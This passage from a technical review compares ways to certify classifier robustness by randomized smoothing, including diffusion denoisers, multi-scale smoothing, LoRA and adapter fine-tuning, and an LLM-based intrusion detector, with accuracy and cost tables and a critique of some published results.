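Because one diffusion model handles every noise level, a system can try several levels on the same image without storing extra networks. Jeong and Shin use this in multi-scale smoothing, which reduces the trade-off between accuracy and radius. The system starts at the highest noise level, such as σ = 1.0, and returns a class if it gets more than half of the votes. Otherwise it tries σ = 0.5 and then σ = 0.25, and it abstains if no level gives a majority. Easy images get the large radii that high noise allows,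 and difficult ones can still get an answer at a lower level.

The certificate has to account for an extra line of attack. Suppose the system returned "cat" at σ = 0.25. An attacker could overturn the vote at that level, or could push some other class above one half at a higher level, so that the system stops earlier with a wrong answer. The certified radius is therefore the smallest of

- σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) at the level that gave the answer, and
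- σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − q) at each higher level, where q is the largest share of the votes that any other class won there.

If "cat" won 99% of the votes at σ = 0.25, the first distance is 0.58. If "dog" won 30% at σ = 1.0, the distance there is 0.52, so the radius is at most 0.52. If "dog" won 45% instead, the radius falls to 0.13.

On ImageNet, with a CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on clean images, this raised smoothed accuracy to 69.0%, from 30.6% at a fixed σ of 1.0. Certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 42.4% at a radius of 0.5 and from 12.6% to 14.6% at 2.0. However, a fixed σ of 0.25 certifies 61.4% at a radius of 0.5, so a fixed noise level is better for a single target radius, as with dual smoothing.

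The cascade is less accurate without the shared denoiser. When Jeong and Shin built it on CIFAR-10 from classifiers that were each trained on one noise level, smoothed accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 80.5% with the diffusion model. Separately trained classifiers are more likely to disagree about an image, and the cascade stops if one of them makes a confident mistake at a high noise level.

Jeong and Shin also fine-tuned the diffusion model to make fewer such mistakes. One added loss rewards a high probability for the correct class. When two noisy copies of an image lead to the same wrong class, another loss pushes the two answers apart, so that the system abstains and moves to a lower noise level. With these changes, smoothed accuracy on ImageNet reached 72.5%. The fine-tuning took about 4 days on eight V100 processors (32 GPU-days, or about $1,500). That is more than noise-training a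 ResNet-50 for all three noise levels, but it leaves the classifier unchanged.

Trying several levels also lengthens certification. An image that goes through all three levels takes three times as long as it would with a single level, but many images don't need all three, so on CIFAR-10 the cascade took about 1.5 times as long on average.

### One network that denoises and classifies

Most of the denoiser's computation goes into producing a full image, although the classifier needs only enough information to choose a label. Lei and colleagues' model, rRCM, does not generate an image. During pretraining it learns to give a noisy image and a slightly less noisy version of it nearly the same internal representation, and to keep the representations of different images apart. Since an image's representation changes little between neighbouring noise levels, the representation of a very noisy image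 is close to that of the clean one. A second loss, on differently cropped and coloured versions of clean images, keeps the model from learning trivial representations. Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned the network with labels and the consistency loss, separately for each noise level.

They compared it with the diffusion method on 500 ImageNet images, placing a classifier the same size as their smaller model after the denoiser.

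| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| rRCM-B | 10,000 | 6 s | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% |
| rRCM-B | 100,000 | 53 s | 76.8% | 63.0% | 45.6% | 28.0% |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The smaller model is 39 times faster than the diffusion method at equal or better accuracy. The 85-fold saving that Lei and colleagues report is an average that includes slower methods. The accuracy comparison depends on the diffusion method using the small classifier, though. With BEiT-L, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, more than either version of rRCM. At a radius of 2.0, the deeper rRCM is ahead, 32.6% to 29.5%.

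Lei and colleagues did not compare their models with Wu and colleagues' noise-trained transformers. The smaller transformer also classifies in a single pass, and it beats even the deeper rRCM at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, for example by 57.9% to 51.2% at 1.0. Both models are trained from scratch on noisy images, so neither helps someone who wants to keep an existing model. Their results suggest that the fastest way to certify is still to train the classifier itself to handle noise.

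### Who pays for the denoiser

The approaches in this section shift computation among the developer of the denoiser, the person who sets up the defence, and the person who runs it. Lei and colleagues measured the times in the last column.

| Approach | Who trained the denoiser | Training left for the user | Noise levels covered | Time for 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise | no denoiser | about 8 GPU-days | one | 8 s |
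| Custom denoiser and ResNet-50 | the user | 8.5 GPU-days | one | not measured |
| Diffusion denoiser | OpenAI | none | all | 3 min 52 s |
| Fine-tuned diffusion denoiser | OpenAI, then the user | 32 GPU-days | all | about the same for each level tried |
| rRCM-B | no denoiser | the whole network | one per fine-tuning run | 6 s |

Users don't have to train the diffusion denoiser because OpenAI already trained and released it for generating images. Such models are easy to find for photographs, but someone who wants to certify a classifier for X-rays or radar images may have to train a diffusion model first, which could cancel the saving.

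Denoising costs about 13 cents per certificate with 10,000 noisy copies, at $2 per GPU-hour, and ten times as much with 100,000. This cost does not depend on the classifier. Certifying 500 test images with 10,000 copies each costs about $60 per noise level, far less than training any large network on noise. But a service that predicts labels for a million images a day, with 100 noisy copies each, would spend about $1,260 a day on denoising and $30 a day on running a base-size classifier. After 8 to 42 days, it would have spent as much on denoising as the estimated $10,000 to $53,000 it cost to train Wu and colleagues' larger transformer.

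## Can retraining be limited to a small part of the model?

Training about 1% of a pretrained model's weights on noisy or denoised images can give nearly the same certificates as training all of them, but it saves much less than 99% of the computation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, cut the number of trained weights by 99%, but their training time fell by only 25%. Starting with a pretrained model saves more because it takes a few passes through the data instead of 90, and full fine-tuning has the same advantage.

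### Fine-tuning all the weights

Full fine-tuning on noisy images is noise-augmented training that starts from the pretrained weights. The developer attaches a new final layer if the classes have changed, adds fresh noise to every labelled image, and trains all the weights at a low learning rate. The pretrained weights already encode what the objects look like, so the network only has to learn to recognise them through the noise.

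A ViT-B/16 has about 87 million weights and needs about 17 billion multiplications per image, four times as many as a ResNet-50. Training it for ten passes through ImageNet, with one noisy copy per image, would take about half the arithmetic of the 90-pass ResNet-50 run, or 4 GPU-days at the same number of multiplications per second.

Fine-tuning can also erase some of what the model learned in pretraining. Developers usually reduce this risk by giving the early layers lower learning rates. For the smaller of their two transformers, Wu and colleagues set each block's learning rate to 65% of the next block's, so the first of the 12 blocks had about 1% of the last block's rate.

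### Three ways to train fewer weights

The most common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to it. A layer that used to compute W₀x now computes

h = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is usually between 1 and 16. LoRA trains r(d + k) weights instead of d × k. In a ViT-B/16, d and k are both 768, so W₀ has 589,824 weights, and at rank 4, B and A have 6,144 in total.

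B starts at zero, so the model's answers are unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ once and store the sum, so LoRA adds no compute to a noisy pass.

Jang and colleagues added rank-4 matrices in two places in each of the transformer's 12 blocks, about 147,000 weights in total. They also trained the final layer, whose 769,000 weights for ImageNet's 1,000 classes made up more than four fifths of the 0.9 million trained weights. The rest of the network changed only through the added matrices, which have 0.17% as many weights as it does.

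Adapters are small networks inserted between the frozen layers. Each one compresses a layer's output into a shorter vector, expands it again and adds the result to the original output. Prompt-tuning leaves the layers unchanged and inserts trainable vectors into the sequence of image patches that the network processes.

### PEFTSmoothing's results

PEFTSmoothing (2024) applies all three techniques to randomized smoothing. It fine-tunes a ViT-B/16 on noisy images, without a denoiser. The next table gives its published certified accuracies under their original column labels. The figures in brackets are labelled "clean accuracy" in the published table.

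| Method | Trained weights | CIFAR-10, "σ = 0.25" | CIFAR-10, "σ = 1.00" | ImageNet, "σ = 0.50" | ImageNet, "σ = 1.00" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 86.6 million | 94.0% (94.0%) | 83.6% (82.8%) | 62.4% (44.1%) | 34.7% (18.3%) |
| Adapters | 3.39 million | 93.6% (91.2%) | 82.8% (87.4%) | 24.1% (23.9%) | 11.4% (0.08%) |
| Prompts | 0.929 million | 96.6% (97.2%) | 87.4% (94.0%) | 38.7% (53.9%) | 16.0% (42.2%) |
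| LoRA | 0.081 million | 98.2% (97.0%) | 94.6% (91.4%) | 61.1% (3.9%) | 39.0% (1.0%) |

The main claim is a certified accuracy above 98% on CIFAR-10, 20 points higher than the best result from denoised smoothing. That comparison appears to mix two different measures.

The same published table lists 61%, 43%, 32% and 22% for Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, under noise levels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These are their certified accuracies at radii of those sizes, not noise levels. Jang and colleagues list identical numbers for many of the same earlier methods and label the columns as radii, so the first table's column labels are wrong for the earlier methods.

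PEFTSmoothing's own rows probably report smoothed accuracy at radius zero for different noise levels. The accompanying discussion reads them that way. With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, certified and clean accuracy are also within two points of each other in every column, although certifying a radius of 1.0 would normally lose many correctly classified images.

If so, the headline result compares PEFTSmoothing's accuracy at radius zero with other methods' accuracy at radius 0.25. The best denoised smoothing system in the comparison certified 76.7% of images at radius 0.25, but its smoothed accuracy, at radius zero, was 88.1%. PEFTSmoothing's lead at radius zero would then be about 10 points for σ = 0.25.

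Even as a smoothed accuracy, 94.6% at σ = 1.0 is hard to believe. At that noise level, Cohen and colleagues' network reached 47% on CIFAR-10, and Jang and colleagues' transformer, with a diffusion denoiser in front of it, reached 49.6%. A ViT-B/16 normally takes 224 × 224 images, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. One possible explanation for the high accuracy is that the noise was added after this enlargement. Each original pixel would then have 49 independent noisy copies, and averaging them would cut the noise from 1.0 to about 0.14. An accuracy above 90% would be unsurprising in that case, but a certified radius of 1.0 on the enlarged image would protect against changes of only 0.14 to the original. This is a guess that the code could confirm or rule out.

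The bracketed figures also can't mean the same thing for every method. For the earlier methods, they are smoothed accuracies, which certified accuracy can never exceed. PEFTSmoothing's certified accuracy often exceeds its bracketed figures, so those are presumably accuracies on clean images without smoothing. A network trained only on noisy images can be less accurate on clean ones, but the gap in Qiu and colleagues' experiments was 7 points at σ = 0.25. The ImageNet LoRA model supposedly classifies 61% of images correctly under noise and 3.9% without it, while the fully fine-tuned model in the same experiment still classified 44% correctly without noise. An error in the evaluation, such as scaling the clean images differently, seems at least as likely a cause as the noise training.

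Comparisons between PEFTSmoothing's own rows are more reliable, because any mislabelling of the columns affects all four methods alike. On ImageNet, LoRA came within about a point of full fine-tuning in one column and was four points ahead in the other, while adapters and prompts were far behind. LoRA scored 61% and 39%, which is worse than the diffusion denoiser whether the columns are radii (71% and 54%) or noise levels (77% and 60%). If they are noise levels, LoRA does about as well as the noise-trained ResNet-50, which scored 57% and 44%.

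LoRA at rank 1 and prompt-tuning with only ten vectors still gave high accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adapting the model to a new dataset and to noise in a single round of fine-tuning worked about as well as using two separate rounds. A developer who already plans to fine-tune a model could therefore adapt it to noise with almost no extra training.

### Where prompts fall short

Prompts make certification slower. PEFTSmoothing reports 0.929 million trained weights, which is consistent with 100 prompt vectors in each of 12 blocks plus a final layer for ten classes. The transformer would then process about 300 vectors per image instead of 200, so every noisy pass would need about 50% more computation.

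Prompts also seem too weak at high noise. Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, report this for PromptSmooth, an earlier method that trained only the text prompts of models that match medical images with written descriptions. Text prompts can change the descriptions the model compares with an image, but not how it processes the noisy image. Shamshad and colleagues therefore train prompts on the image side too, using a few labelled examples.

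Another proposed version needs no labelled examples. It trains LoRA weights at test time to make the model's predictions on noisy inputs more confident. If the weights adapt separately to each image, the usual certificate does not apply, because the proof assumes the same fixed base classifier for the original image and the perturbed one. Adapting once on a batch of images and then freezing the weights would avoid the problem.

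PEFTSmoothing also has a version for models whose weights are secret. It trains a separate network, called a coordinator, to add a prompt to each image before the model receives it. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this version certified 83% of images, compared with 60% for a custom denoiser, and did about as well as a diffusion denoiser. The doubts about where the noise is added apply here too. Because the model provides no gradients, training has to use the model's answers to estimate how to change the coordinator, and a commercial service would charge for each request.

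### Why training fewer weights saves little computation

PEFTSmoothing's comparison measures computation by the number of trained weights. This is misleading for the diffusion denoiser, which counts as 52.5 million weights even though anyone can download it already trained. It is also misleading for training in general. The custom denoiser in the comparison has 0.56 million weights, fewer than the prompts, but training Salman and colleagues' ImageNet denoiser took about as long as training a ResNet-50, which has 26 million weights, on noisy images.

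The backward pass of a training step has two parts, and each takes roughly as much compute as the forward pass. The first passes the error signal from the last layer towards the first, and the second combines that signal with each layer's input to calculate how each weight should change.

LoRA freezes the large weight matrices, so it avoids most of the work of computing weight gradients. It still needs the whole forward pass, and if the first block has trainable matrices, the error signal must also travel back through all the other blocks to reach them. LoRA therefore reduces the computation per training step by at most about a third. Training only the final layer would remove nearly all of the backward pass, but the frozen layers would handle noise as badly as before.

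Jang and colleagues' measurement fits this estimate. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, fine-tuning all 87 million weights took 11.2 GPU-days and fine-tuning 0.9 million with LoRA took 8.4, or about $540 and $400 at $2 per GPU-hour. Both times include running a large diffusion denoiser on two noisy copies of each training image, which takes equally long however many classifier weights are trained. At the speed that Lei and colleagues measured for this denoiser, five passes through ImageNet would take about 3.4 GPU-days. Subtracting that leaves 7.8 and 5.0 GPU-days for the classifier, so LoRA cuts the classifier's training time by about a third. This fraction is approximate because the two teams used different processors.

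LoRA saves much more memory than computation. The usual optimiser stores a gradient and two running averages for every trained weight, which takes 12 bytes per weight at standard precision. For a ViT-B/16, this takes about 1 gigabyte, which hardly matters on a modern graphics card. For a language model with 8 billion weights, it takes 96 gigabytes, so full fine-tuning would need several cards.

PEFTSmoothing's LoRA weights also take less storage, about 0.3 megabytes for each noise level compared with about 350 for a fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16. Disk space is cheap, so the practical benefit is that the original model stays unchanged. A company can keep one copy of the model, load the LoRA weights for the σ it needs, and remove them for clean images. Its earlier tests of the original model remain valid, and it can get certificates without giving up accuracy on ordinary images.

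### An adapter larger than the model

Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, put the trainable part beside the frozen network instead of inside it. The frozen network turns a noisy image into a list of features, and a second network, the certifying adapter, turns the same noisy image into a correction. A trainable final layer classifies the sum:

F(x) = final layer(frozen features(x) + adapter(x)).

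The user trains one adapter per noise level and keeps a single copy of the large network. Deng and colleagues also combine adapters for several noise levels in one classifier by adding their corrections together, so every noisy pass has to run every adapter.

On CIFAR-10, adapters added to networks already trained on noise certified 65.1% of images at a radius of 1.0 and 43.9% at 2.25. The best of the nine earlier results in the paper's comparison reached 41.2% and 19.0%. Certifying a radius of 2.25 requires a σ of about 1.0 and the right class on 98.8% of noisy copies. At that noise level, Cohen and colleagues' network classifies most noisy copies correctly for only 47% of images.

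Nothing in the method explains such a jump. Deng and colleagues also used an adapter larger than the network it adapted. They put the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, which have about 11 million weights, beside a 110-layer ResNet with 1.7 million. The adapter may have been doing most of the classifying, in which case the experiment is closer to training a new network from scratch than to adapting an old one. Training the ResNet-18 alone on noisy images would test this. For vision transformers, they used rank-4 LoRA as the adapter, which is a fairer test of whether retraining a small part of the model is enough.

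### Fine-tuning on denoised images

Jang and colleagues keep the diffusion denoiser and fine-tune the classifier that follows it. Their method, FT-CADIS, is designed to leave out images that the denoiser has hallucinated, because training on them with the original label teaches the classifier something false.

1. Make several noisy copies, denoise them, and run the classifier on each.
2. Keep the copies that the classifier labels correctly, and treat the rest as hallucinated. If none are correct, keep the one with the highest score for the correct class.
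3. Train on the copies that remain, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
4. If all the copies were correct, also search near the denoised images for the small change that moves the prediction furthest from its average, and train the classifier to resist it.

The classifier's answers don't reliably show whether an image is hallucinated, because the classifier can also get a good image wrong. Jang and colleagues therefore select images again at every training step, as the classifier adapts to denoised images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 to 32.4%, from 27.3% when images were selected only once at the start.

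The ImageNet experiment used LoRA to adapt a ViT-B/16 pretrained on two billion image-caption pairs. The table compares the adapted model's certified accuracy with that of two earlier systems.

| Radius | Denoiser and unchanged BEiT-L (305 million weights) | Denoiser and ViT-B/16 with LoRA (87 million) | ViT-B trained on noise, no denoiser (87 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 71.9% | 69.6% |
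| 1.0 | 54.3% | 60.1% | 57.9% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 45.8% | 47.8% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

Fine-tuning a small part of a smaller classifier thus removes most of the denoiser's weakness at large radii and lets it match Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer, which was trained on noisy images throughout. Their larger transformer is still ahead at every radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues reported slightly higher figures than Jang and colleagues for a classifier of the same size, but they tested 100 ImageNet images, while Jang and colleagues tested 1,000.

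Part of the gain at large radii comes with a loss of smoothed accuracy, as it does with CAT-RS, the noise-training method that inspired FT-CADIS. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, ordinary fine-tuning on all the denoised images gave a smoothed accuracy of 54.4% and certified 28.1% of images at a radius of 1.0, while FT-CADIS gave 48.1% and 32.5%. The search for difficult changes can also make training fail. When Jang and colleagues applied it to every image, including those with hallucinated copies, certified accuracy was about 10% or 11% at every radius, which suggests that the classifier was returning one class for everything.

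Certification remains slow. Using eight RTX 3090 cards, Jang and colleagues took about 4 minutes to certify each ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies. Certifying their 1,000 test images therefore took about 3 GPU-days per noise level if each card handled its own images, or 22 GPU-days if all eight shared the work on each image. Training took 8.4 GPU-days.

### A language model that detects intrusions

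The same approach works on language models, whose size makes full retraining even harder. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies two models with 8 billion weights each, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, that classify network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. A program measures features of a connection, such as packet sizes and port numbers. Smoothing adds noise to these numbers before the program writes them out as text for the model.

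Li adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as 14 of the 25 features in one dataset. The certificate covers only changes to those features. Li trains the model with rank-16 LoRA for five passes over one clean copy and two noisy copies of each example, with noise at σ = 0.25. For LLaMA3-8B, this trains about 14 million weights, or 0.2% of the model, on one graphics card with 97 GB of memory.

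The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05. The test sets contain equal numbers of examples from each class.

| Dataset and model | Guessing | Trained on clean features | Trained on noisy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 25% | 20.6% | 76% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 25% | 14.4% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 33% | 33.3% | 82% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 33% | 56.7% | 100% |

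Language models trained on clean data therefore fail in much the same way as image classifiers. LLaMA3-8B's 33.3% on HIKARI-2021 again suggests that it gave the same answer for every connection.

Certified accuracy depended heavily on the number of noisy copies of each training example in a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, which covers traffic from household and industrial devices. With two copies, it was 4% for LLaMA3-8B and 10% for Qwen3-8B. With four, it rose to 76% and 69%. But the same change lowered LLaMA3-8B's result on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%, so a developer has to tune the number of copies for each dataset.

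The training noise also has to match the smoothing noise. When Li added noise to all the features at test time, the LLaMA3-8B model trained with LoRA on noise in 14 features fell from 76% to 4% on CIC-IDS-2018. A version trained on noise in all the features reached 57% in the same test.

These experiments don't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning or show that a language model is the right tool. Li also smoothed XGBoost and LightGBM, two standard programs that classify tables of numbers with decision trees, without training them on noise. On RT-IoT2022, XGBoost certified 74% and LightGBM 67%, about the same as the language models after noise training with four copies. On CIC-IDS-2018, they certified 53% and 37%, less than the noise-trained language models.

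Certifying a language model takes so long that Li used only 200 noisy copies per connection to estimate p_A, which limits the radius to about 1.8σ. Certifying one model on one dataset at three noise levels took one to two hours, or roughly 15 to 30 noisy passes per second. At that speed, the standard 100,000 copies would take one to two hours for a single connection. LoRA makes it possible to train on one graphics card, but it doesn't make certification faster.

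### Comparing the options

The next table compares the main options on ImageNet. Training costs are for one noise level, and some are estimates. Times are for 10,000 noisy copies of one image.

| Option | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | Training (GPU-days) | Time per image | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, unchanged BEiT-L | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | none | about 8 min | the model's answers |
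| Denoiser, ViT-B/16 with LoRA | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% | 8.4 | about 4 min | the model's weights |
| LoRA on noisy images, no denoiser | unclear | unclear | unclear | probably under 4 | about 5 s | the model's weights |
| ViT-B, noisy pretraining, all weights | 69.6% | 57.9% | 35.4% | 55 to 300 | about 5 s | the training data |
| ResNet-50 from scratch on noise | 49% | 37% | 19% | about 8 | 8 s | the training data |

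The estimate for noisy pretraining is based on a count of multiplications, as is the one for Wu and colleagues' larger transformer. It is a range because the two reference runs differ in speed. The estimate for LoRA without a denoiser assumes ten passes through ImageNet with one noisy copy per image.

A user who can only send images to a model, without access to its weights, has to use a denoiser, or a black-box prompt if the early results for that method hold up. Fine-tuning the model behind the denoiser requires the weights and costs about $400 per noise level, but it gives clearly better certificates at large radii. Training all the weights costs about $140 more and gave an average certified radius of 1.013, compared with 1.001 for LoRA. For a model of this size, the main reason to choose LoRA is that it leaves the original weights unchanged.

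The number of certificates affects the total cost more than the fine-tuning method does. At about 13 cents of denoising per certificate, running the denoiser costs as much as training with LoRA after about 3,100 certificates. Someone who needs many more would benefit from LoRA without a denoiser, which costs little to train and run. The only ImageNet results for this approach are the mislabelled ones in PEFTSmoothing, which are below the diffusion denoiser's however the labels are interpreted. Jang and colleagues' losses could be applied to this approach directly, with noisy images in place of denoised ones.
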